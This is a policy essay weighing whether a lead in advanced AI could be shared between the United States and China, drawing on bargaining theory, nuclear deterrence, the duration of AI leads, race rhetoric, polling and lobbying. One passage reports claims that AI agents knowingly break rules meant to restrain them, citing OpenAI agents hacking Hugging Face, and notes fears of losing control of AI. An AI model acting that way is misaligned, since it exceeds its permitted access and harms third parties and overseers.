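Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. This makes the problem worse than Goddard's account suggests, because voters who may punish a leader for sharing the lead are much less likely to punish one for breaking a promise to share it.

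Patell and Guest point out that the officials making the promise may also be replaced, or may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Even if Chinese leaders trusted the current American government, which they have little reason to do, they would still have to guess what a later one would want. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival, though they admit that the more promising methods are technically difficult.

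There is some precedent for holding back. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war. But the Soviet Union could retaliate, so the United States gave up less by holding back than a state with a decisive advantage would.

Describing AI differently does not bind A. Even if A's leader announced that supremacy could be shared, A could still keep 3.9 of the last 4, and B would still do better by attacking.

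### A deal that depends on a forecast

Powell's model assumes both sides know q. For AI, nobody knows it, because it depends on machines that don't exist yet. B has to act on a guess, and even a wrong guess can lead to war. Patell and Guest think it isn't at all clear that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, but they argue that a rival might attack because it believed AI could.

Winner-take-all claims are guesses about q. The claim that the leader in AI will rule the world implies that everyone else's chance of resisting will be close to zero. Suppose B expected q to be 0.4, but speeches and essays persuade it that q is 0.05. The two sides then lose a deal worth 2.5 to each, though neither country's weapons have changed and nobody has called anything sacred or indivisible. So rhetoric can destroy a deal even if Powell is right about why deals fail.

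The same reasoning gives grounds for hope, because B doesn't need to be certain that A will behave well. Suppose B expects one of two outcomes over the last four periods. Either A gains a decisive advantage and exploits it, which leaves B with 0.1, or the balance stays as it is, which leaves B with 1.9. B will wait as long as it puts the chance of the first outcome below about 28 per cent. If B sees a 50 per cent chance that A will gain the advantage and a 50 per cent chance that A would then exploit it, the chance of the bad outcome is 25 per cent, and B waits. If the chance of A gaining the advantage rose to 80 per cent, the chance of the bad outcome would be 40 per cent, and B would attack.

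Patell and Guest make this point without the numbers. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy anybody. Each doubt reduces how much reassurance Washington has to give. The rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the United States has to show restraint only until the rival catches up.

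The American claims affect more than one of these doubts. Aschenbrenner's claim that states with superintelligence will completely dominate the rest gives Beijing a reason to raise its estimate of the danger, while his offer of non-interference gives it a reason to lower that estimate. "We win, they lose" gives Beijing a reason to raise its estimate and offers nothing in return.

The leading state would find it hard to correct such a belief. Suppose A's engineers tell their government that the lead will be modest and that B will still have a 40 per cent chance in a war. A could tell B this, but a state planning to dominate B would say the same thing to keep B from acting until it was too late. An American diplomat who made this argument in Beijing would also have to explain why the president keeps telling voters that whoever wins AI wins.

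## Does a lead in AI give lasting control over rivals?

People who think AI supremacy is actually impossible to share expect the leader to dominate even a nuclear-armed rival. If a lead is too small or too brief for that, the technology allows a settlement, and any deadlock must come from what the rivals say or fear.

In the bargaining model, how much A gains from its lead depends heavily on whether B can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Suppose A's lead gives it a 95 per cent chance of winning a war against B in either case. If B can still destroy several of A's cities, and A counts that as losing 0.9 of the prize, A expects only 0.05 from fighting and would rather accept almost any deal. If A can disarm B first, so that it loses only 0.01 by fighting, A expects 0.94 and will leave B next to nothing.

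### Why Fearon expects retaliation to survive

James Fearon, whose 1995 article supplied the bargaining theory, thinks AGI is unlikely to help any state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear power. He defines AGI broadly enough to include superintelligence. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House produced with RAND.

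Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power. Now invading it is too dangerous, and the United States, with thousands more warheads, hasn't even persuaded it to stop building its own. Fearon concludes that even a country made enormously richer by AGI couldn't conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

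Fearon compares wars between non-nuclear powers to wrestling matches, which depend on size and strength, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, which go to the side that will run the greater risk. A weak government fighting for survival can outbid a strong one that merely wants to expand. Fearon still expects an AI leader to gain something in less vital disputes, just as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But governments can usually divide stakes of that kind.

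To escape retaliation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. A first strike would have to find submarines, missile trucks, bombers and buried stockpiles and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation, so even AGI would have no real test data from which to estimate the chance of success. A cyberattack on the rival's communications would probably disable them only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

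A rival could get around a missile defence with decoys or missiles that change course at random. It could also use other delivery systems, as Russia is doing with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. It might smuggle small bombs into the other country in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

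Fearon also objects to arguments that credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AGI could do anything, racing to build it wouldn't make sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. He would rather ask what AGI could not do. For example, it couldn't predict a general's route of attack if the general chose it by tossing a coin in private.

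Fearon's case against a confident first strike is strong, because a leader has to be so sure of success. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a first strike is worthwhile only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, where π is the chance that the strike works, V the value of success, D the damage if it fails and I the cost of preparing it. If preparation costs nothing, π has to exceed 95 per cent when failure is 20 times as bad as success is good, and 99 per cent when failure is 100 times as bad.

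The paper treats a race to AGI differently, on the grounds that the winner will dominate in every domain and the loser will have no second strike. Fearon denies this premise, so the model can't show that he is wrong.

### The reply that nuclear weapons only buy time

Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is true, but most of Fearon's essay is about specific obstacles to disarming a nuclear power, which the reply doesn't remove.

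A better reply is that Fearon's countermeasures take time to build, and he acknowledges that time lags could matter. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that states generally need a very long time to modify their strategic weapons. If AI greatly speeds up science, a rival might find new ways to defeat those weapons faster than their owner can fix them. The paper says constant innovation could probably always preserve some ability to retaliate, but warns that this could lead to a destabilising arms race.

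*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay that takes superintelligence seriously, argues that intercontinental missiles arrived gradually enough for each superpower to adapt, but that the United States would have been tempted to strike if it had had finished missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. According to the essay, a first strike or a missile defence would probably not be enough alone, since the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably stop a single North Korean missile. But a strike might destroy most of the weapons and leave few enough for a defence to intercept.

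A leader could also use its growing economy and army to demand a series of small concessions, as Fearon described in 1996. The threat of nuclear retaliation is less useful against such demands, because no single concession is worth a nuclear war.

Even so, the essay concludes that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent. China could use its own AI industry to protect its weapons, and an American government wouldn't attack unless it was almost certain of success. Each delay would give China more time to adapt. Russia is more exposed because, despite its large arsenal, it has almost no ability to compete in AI. Smaller nuclear powers are even more exposed. So the United States and China, which talk most about winning, may be the least able to dominate each other, while much of the rest of the world could lose its independence to one or both of them.

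The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the defender can adapt, but an attacker with better AI can adapt faster. The attacker could also strike without warning in peacetime, when most missiles, trucks and bombers are in known places and only a few submarines are hidden at sea. pimpale guesses that an attacker would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead in AI into the ability to disarm a rival. A defender that suspected this could keep more of its submarines and trucks on the move, which would make a surprise attack much harder.

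Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that they expect nuclear deterrence to be fairly robust. Winter-Levy concedes that one side could be vulnerable for short periods. From the 1960s to the 1980s the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but it never used that advantage to attack. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be disastrous for an attacker.

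Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. She admits that a very fast jump in AI capabilities "could really change the calculus". Both sides of this argument therefore largely agree that a rival close behind the leader could protect itself and that one far behind might not be able to.

### Being only slightly behind

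Claims about decisive advantage usually compare a country that has superintelligence with one that has none. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, for example, argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly invent weapons that give it "stunning battlefield advantages". In a close race, though, the rival would have AI scientists that are nearly as good.

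In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a lead in AI may not give a country control over a close rival. They imagine AI improving through numbered levels. An AI at level 30 might dominate a country whose AI is at level 15 without dominating one at level 29. Supporters of racing seem to assume that at some level an AI dominates everything below it, including the level just before. The level 30 AI would also easily dominate today's systems, but that is little evidence of how it would do against its actual rival.

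Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their doubts about a decisive advantage to revise a table of payoffs. In the version that supports racing, a country gets 4 from racing alone and 3 if both sides hold back, so it races whatever the other does. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, so the country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. They warn that only the order of these numbers matters. Someone who thinks a decisive advantage is slightly less likely but still very valuable could keep the payoff for racing alone above 3 and reject their conclusion.

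The levels also have no set duration. If each takes a year, a country needs a fifteen-year lead to reach level 30 while its rival is still at level 15. If AI research speeds up until each level takes a month, a fifteen-month lead is enough. So the argument makes a decisive advantage less likely only if leads are short compared with the time each level takes.

### How long leads have lasted

So far leads have been short. pimpale roughly estimated the American lead over China at seven months in 2026. At the rate of progress Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed for the period before AI automates research, a seven-month lead makes the leader's systems about twice as efficient as the follower's. But pimpale thinks a country would need two to five years to turn a lead into the means to disarm a rival. Unless the follower stopped improving or the lead grew, the follower would get similar tools long before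 the leader could finish.

Leads between companies are even shorter. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in the Perry World House collection that decisions by private companies change the competitive balance over weeks and months rather than years.

One reason a lead may not last is that following is often easier than leading. *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument by Brundage and Grace Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward costs more than catching up with it. A follower can also use distillation, training its own model on the answers of a better one. In early 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. A follower can distill a model through ordinary paid access, without breaking into anything.

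Theft could also keep a lead in AI from lasting. Brundage reports that a hacker got into OpenAI in 2023 and that the United States accused a Chinese national of stealing AI secrets from Google in 2024. A widely used scale of AI security has five levels, and only the highest is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and that reaching 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months. In August 2026 the policy researcher Helen Toner was still making a similar point, and Rendall and colleagues cite her among those who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

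A rival that steals the leader's model gets it as it was on the day of the theft, and still needs chips to run it and skilled people to improve it. If the leader is improving quickly, the copy will soon be out of date.

Capabilities also spread through open publication and when staff change jobs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that many of the best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and that researchers still move between leading companies and countries. They take this as evidence that no real race to AGI had begun when they wrote in 2025.

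Leads in AI are short now, but they could grow. pimpale suspects that the leading companies are close together largely because researchers carry secrets from one to the next, and expects that to change if governments start treating AI research as a national security matter. The United States could stop publishing models, lock down its laboratories and restrict whom they hire. A seven-month gap under today's fairly open conditions might then become much longer. Talk of an AI race would have helped to lengthen the lead if it persuaded the government to take these steps.

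### What could make a lead grow

Patell and Guest list several reasons why the United States might reach powerful AI well before anyone else, including compounding effects that turn a small early lead into a much larger one. The main such effect is AI improving AI, which coding agents have arguably begun to do.

However, the share of the work that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster research goes. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that pimpale applies to AI research, the parts that can't be sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go five times as fast. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up would need AI to do at least 90 per cent. The last few tasks matter most, and they may be the slowest, such as waiting for an experiment to finish on a limited supply of chips.

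Even full automation wouldn't guarantee a runaway lead, because new ideas may get harder to find. Suppose the leader takes 12 months to double its AI's efficiency and its rival is seven months behind, which makes the leader about 1.5 times as efficient. Suppose, too, that AI now does all the research, so each doubling in efficiency also doubles the research effort. The result depends on how much more effort each new doubling needs:

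- If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much effort as the last, it takes three-quarters as long. The leader needs 12 months, then 9, then just under 7. After ten doublings, it is about 20 times as efficient as its rival.
- If each doubling takes 2.5 times as much effort as the last, it takes a quarter longer. After four doublings, the leader is only about 1.2 times as efficient as its rival.

In both cases the rival is still seven months behind. The dividing line between them is the point where each doubling takes exactly twice the effort of the last, and researchers disagree about which side of it AI research is on. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this kind of growth is unlikely to last long, and *Against racing to AGI* points to a reply by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think it matters whether the improvement comes from software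 or hardware, presumably because software can improve on existing chips while better hardware needs new factories.

Computing power is probably the strongest current support for a lasting American lead. Brundage notes that American companies such as Nvidia, with partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Chip factories are also much harder to copy than software. But Brundage cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese companies got around American export controls by flying suitcases full of hard drives abroad, where they could use chips they couldn't buy at home. China may also make more of its own chips over time. pimpale thinks that China's greater industrial capacity gives it an advantage if powerful AI takes longer to arrive.

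A lead that depends on chips would be unusually easy to share, because governments can count chips, sell them and agree on quotas. Dividing a lead that came from a secret algorithm would be much harder. So the best evidence for an American lead is also evidence that the two governments have something to bargain with.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Katzke and Futerman, expect rapid improvement to make AI harder to control, and they add that a state that loses control of its AI has no decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to restrain them, citing August 2026 reports of OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face. The risk of losing control is a good reason for a government not to want a runaway lead, but it should do little to reassure a rival, since an AI that nobody controls could threaten both countries.

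### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, doubts that being first matters as much as talk of an AI race implies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rose in past industrial revolutions more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies than by inventing them first or dominating the newest industry.

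In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals and much of science, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this largely to American success in training ordinary mechanical engineers who could bring new machine tools into many industries. A century later Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding argues that American firms were better at spreading computing through the rest of the economy.

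Ding and Allan Dafoe applied a similar argument to armies in a 2023 article, using the example of electricity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on it to argue that AI is unlikely to quickly bring military dominance, because an army still needs large numbers of drones and other weapons. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman cite the same article to argue that gradual gains would spread across borders. Fearon makes a related argument that the most important military benefits of AGI may go to whoever uses it to make weapons factories far more efficient, which depends on politics and organisation as well as AI.

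If Ding is right, being the first to build AGI wouldn't decide which country dominates. The advantage would build up visibly over decades, giving rivals time to negotiate or catch up. But his argument also weakens the case that theft will keep countries level. China could steal an American model quickly, but it couldn't steal the companies and engineers that know how to use it. A country that spreads AI well through its economy might therefore gain its lead more slowly and keep it for longer.

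Ding's argument rests on a handful of industrial revolutions, none of them driven by a technology that could do the work of an engineer. If AI can train workers, redesign factories and write the software that connects it to old machines, it may remove some of the shortages that slowed electricity and computing. Building power stations, negotiating between departments and testing weapons would still take time. Ding's history is a good reason to expect delays, but we can't use it to predict how long they will last if AI helps to shorten them.

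### What today's gaps can show

A seven-month gap shows that followers can stay close now, while companies leak information, models are published and people still do much of the research. It is evidence against the claim that the race is already over. It is weak evidence about superintelligence, because a seven-month lead could mean almost no difference in power or an enormous one, depending on how fast AI is improving.

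Comparisons of AI models also measure the wrong thing for judging control over rivals. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often off target. A model that scores higher in mathematics or programming isn't necessarily better at finding submarines. Companies also use some models internally before releasing them, so the gap between public models may be smaller or larger than the real one.

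One useful observation would be whether AI keeps improving faster as it takes over more of the research, even when the supply of chips stays about the same. If each doubling arrives sooner than the last and followers fall further behind in what their systems can do, Bostrom and Aschenbrenner's argument becomes much stronger. If doublings slow down and followers stay close, there may never be a supremacy to share.

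The other observation would come from a navy testing whether its AI can find its own submarines while their crews use decoys and try to hide. If the AI repeatedly failed, that would support Fearon's confidence in countermeasures. If it found every submarine for months, his confidence would look misplaced, at least until the crews found new ways to hide. The government would almost certainly keep either result secret, and a rival would have little reason to believe what it announced. Even a successful test would cover only part of a first strike.

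## Does race rhetoric change what governments will accept?

Under Goddard's theory of lock-in, talk of an AI race will lead a government to turn down deals it would otherwise have accepted, because its leaders' own public claims have made compromise too damaging.

Researchers have mostly studied what happens before governments decide what to accept. They have counted how often the press describes AI as a race, asked voters what they think after reading about China, and traced how companies used race rhetoric to win contracts and defeat laws.

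### Counting race talk in the press

*Mainframes*, published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides an early count of race rhetoric about AI. It searched more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs had published between 2012 and 2019 for language describing AI as a race or battle. The number of articles with such language grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015, two years before China announced its 2030 target.

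Most writers used race language to explain events. Those who used it to argue for a change of policy came most often from the technology industry, the US Senate and the Defense Department, and abroad from the French and Russian governments.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) extended the count to 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. About 125,000 of the articles mentioned AI, and the researchers found 1,702 uses of race language. Race language was the most common of the four themes they looked for, ahead of killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush. But in 2020 only 1.3 per cent of articles about AI used it.

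Even that figure probably overstates how much journalists wrote about a race between countries. The search looked for words such as "battle" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it also caught competition between companies. Three press release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702 uses, about 30 per cent, so a good part of this race talk was presumably companies writing about themselves.

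Imbrie and colleagues noticed that specialist foreign policy outlets began writing about AI in more varied ways, while the general press converged on the theme of competition. They suggest that the specialists' earlier language may have shaped public opinion. The timing fits this explanation, but the general press could equally have been responding to China's plan or to the companies' publicity.

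Both counts end before ChatGPT appeared and before Andreessen and Aschenbrenner wrote their essays, so race talk may be much more common now. How often race talk appears is also a poor guide to how firmly it commits governments. A president who promises to win may find it hard to back down even if newspapers hardly mention the promise. Press releases about a "battle for talent" don't commit governments to anything, however many there are.

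### An experiment on American opinion

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report an experiment that tested whether hearing about a race changes people's minds, which they ran as part of a survey of 2,000 Americans. The Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on the experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, explains the design.

Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The researchers then assigned people at random to read nothing more or to read one of three short news articles:

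- An official of the National Security Council called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and called for AI that benefits all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant "giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

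The article about staying ahead of China had little effect on either answer. Only Musk's warning made a clear difference, cutting agreement with the military statement by 27 per cent. None of the articles changed support for cooperation much. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, so whether someone wanted to compete with China barely predicted whether they wanted to cooperate with it.

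This is weak evidence against the idea that race talk makes the public refuse a deal. All the participants had already read about an arms race, so the groups differed only slightly in how much race talk they saw. A group that had read nothing about a race might have been more willing to cooperate. The examples of cooperation were also mild, such as joint research and common safety standards, and someone could accept those but still refuse an equal split of the world's AI chips. Hawking's warning about war had no clear effect although Musk's did, so the messenger or the exact wording may have mattered as much as the argument.

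No later experiment seems to vary race talk in this way. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger experiment on a related question, with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI, whose features varied at random, and their choices were used to estimate how much each feature mattered. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation ahead of safety.

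The preference for international over national rules was much smaller, at about three points. It was clear in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental policy, where people's views follow their country's competitive position.

Race rhetoric is another possible explanation for weaker support for international rules in the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, but two findings count against it. Chinese respondents were more opposed to such rules than American respondents, although winner-take-all claims are much more common in the United States. People also favoured international rules more strongly for AI in warfare than for AI in workplaces or policing, although race rhetoric should weaken support most in warfare.

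### Polls on leading and slowing down

Polls give opposite impressions depending on whether the question mentions a trade-off. In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. Seventy-two per cent rated it at least 6 out of 10, and 37 per cent rated it 10, according to *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025).

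Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a lower figure than the earlier poll, from a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. Forty-three per cent said American leadership was extremely or very important, 34 per cent said somewhat important, and 22 per cent said not too or not at all important. The two polls used different scales, so the lower figure doesn't show that people had come to care less.

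Leadership in AI gets less support when pollsters set it against safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if that might mean ceding the lead in AI to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even given that risk. The company had found something similar among 2,299 voters a year earlier. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes another poll with a similar result, though the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers' groups that wants rules on AI, paid for it.

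In the bargaining example, signing a partial deal ruled out a settlement only if A's leader lost support worth more than 0.2 of the prize by signing it. These polls don't measure that loss, but they suggest that an American president could slow AI down for safety without losing much support. Many voters also don't know which country is ahead, so they will find it hard to tell whether a treaty has lost their country the lead. Thirty-six per cent of Pew's respondents thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure.

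But slowing down under your own rules is different from sharing AI technology with Beijing. TIME reported on a poll of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, in which 63 per cent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, while 14 per cent disagreed. Voters who would accept second place for the sake of safety might still punish a leader for sharing the technology.

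RAND also found that people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. It concluded that the worry comes from a general sense of rivalry with China rather than from fears about AI. If so, the worry would remain even if politicians stopped talking about an AI race.

### How companies used the race in Washington

Voters seem fairly flexible, so race rhetoric may matter more for its effect on officials. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies promoted the race in Washington. Transformer's article draws heavily on the paper.

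When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. A year earlier, Sam Altman had told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided it was just a sales pitch.

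By 2025, appeals to the AI race with China were routine. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, and used the rivalry to support every policy it proposed. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

The record is more mixed than that:

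| Who used the race | What they wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI | The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts |
| A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt | Tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment | Broad controls on chips and equipment in October 2022 |
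| Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests | The governor vetoed the bill in 2024 |
| Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Fewer rules for AI companies | The ban passed the House in May 2025 but did not become law |
| Nvidia | Freer exports of chips | The government allowed some H200 chips to go to China |

These outcomes don't prove that the argument worked. California's governor objected that the bill singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses, so he might have vetoed it even if nobody had mentioned China. The Pentagon has its own reasons for buying AI. Policy tracing can show who made an argument, whom they knew and what they got, but it can't show what the government would have done without them.

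The Transformer article that traces this history discloses that the publication's main funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, which the article lists among the organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Several of the officials behind the 2022 controls on China's access to chips had overlapped at CSET, an institution that was wary of race language. Its researchers warned in *Mainframes* that an arms race could make cooperation harder.

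Companies that wanted to avoid regulation gained the most consistently from race rhetoric. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that since the mid-2010s industry has invoked a US-China AI arms race more than anyone else, mostly to resist regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief behind this the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri thinks it rests on three false promises: that speed will produce a lasting lead, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that the country will be safer as a result.

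Abiri's best evidence is against the claim that a lead in AI will last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Politicians who cite a lasting lead as a reason to give up safety rules are therefore claiming more than the evidence supports, and this is the case where it is fair to blame rhetoric. But most of his examples are about domestic laws. On foreign policy, he notes that Trump threatened to withdraw from international AI agreements and pressed allies to deregulate. That shows a government avoiding international rules, which isn't the same as refusing a particular bargain with China.

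### Other explanations for the same policies

The race language stayed much the same while American policy changed direction. The Biden administration used it to justify keeping advanced chips away from China, and the Trump administration has used it to justify exporting American chips and software as widely as possible. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Since both administrations used the language, it can't explain the change in policy.

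A change in beliefs about AGI explains it better. Key people in the Biden administration thought AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it lasting dominance, which would make a country's chip supply critical. Several of Trump's advisers think no such moment is near. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Someone who doesn't expect AGI to settle the competition has less reason to refuse to sell chips to a rival.

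Commercial interests changed too. Phenomenal World (2025), an online magazine on political economy, argues that American technology companies were earning as much as they could under the hardware controls and were looking abroad. So companies that had benefited from talk of a Chinese threat also had reasons to want Chinese customers.

Legal scholars Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) offer another explanation in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*. They argue that each side's strategy depends on its constitutional powers and legal institutions as well as on foreign threats. An American president can restrict exports largely on his own authority but needs Congress to pass a law regulating AI companies. Controls on China could therefore be common and domestic rules rare regardless of race rhetoric.

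Race rhetoric can also support policies its promoters dislike. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that tying AI to national security encourages the government to review and license American AI as well as to shut foreigners out. Companies that invoked China to oppose regulation may therefore have strengthened the argument for it.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

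Public evidence mostly suggests that China doesn't want the same prize as the US, at least not yet, though winner-take-all claims about a race between them usually assume that it does. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It is mainly about using AI in many industries to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, does say that the country will explore ways to develop general AI, but it doesn't commit to a particular method.

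The government's actions fit this. It has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI the American way would need. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

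China may also avoid this race because it expects to lose it. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI. He said Chinese developers instead compete on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing wants them to.

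There is some evidence that China may be racing to superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on such a race, but they limit this conclusion to its public behaviour. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China had started to talk about superintelligence. A government that feared falling behind would have good reason to hide a project, although the data centres would be hard to conceal. An official plan that doesn't mention AGI is decent evidence of China's priorities when it was written, but those priorities could have changed a year later.

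If the two governments do want different things, a deal should be easier. In the original bargaining example, every gain for A is a loss for B. If A cared mainly about having the most advanced models and B about spreading AI through its factories, each could give up what it valued less. American officials who are convinced that China wants superintelligence would miss such a bargain, so race talk could do harm by misrepresenting China's aims. That harm is much easier to undo than lock-in, since better information about China would correct the mistake.

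### Reactions in China to words and export controls

Race talk might also affect what Beijing will accept. The most direct evidence is a remark Samm Sacks heard at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, held as the Trump administration released its AI plan. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

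Goddard's theory predicts this effect, in which a claim weakens moderates on the other side. But the evidence is one person's secondhand remark, and it is about China's own safety rules. A Chinese government that became less interested in guardrails might still agree to divide chips or accept inspections.

Most writers who see China's position hardening blame American actions more than American rhetoric. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes how American technology controls and China's responses feed each other, and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that trying to slow Chinese AI companies could lead to conflict and undo progress on a global safety framework. According to Phenomenal World, the chip controls were at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as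 to contain it.

The timing makes it hard to separate the effect of race rhetoric from that of export controls. Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative, which condemns technological monopolies, a year after the October 2022 controls and four months after Andreessen's essay. He could have been responding to either or neither. Beijing probably also treats export controls as a sign of what Washington intends, so even a perfect record of dates wouldn't fully separate the two effects.

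A better test is the period beginning in December 2025, when the United States was loosening its chip controls but still talking about winning. The Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions, for example, and in 2026 Trump was still promising to win. If Chinese officials became readier to make concessions after the loosening, it would suggest that controls had bothered them more than rhetoric. The two presidents were on friendly terms by late 2026, but too much else had changed to tell whether the looser controls were the reason. Rendall and colleagues cite the loosening as evidence that the United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race.

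### The reply that the rivalry is real

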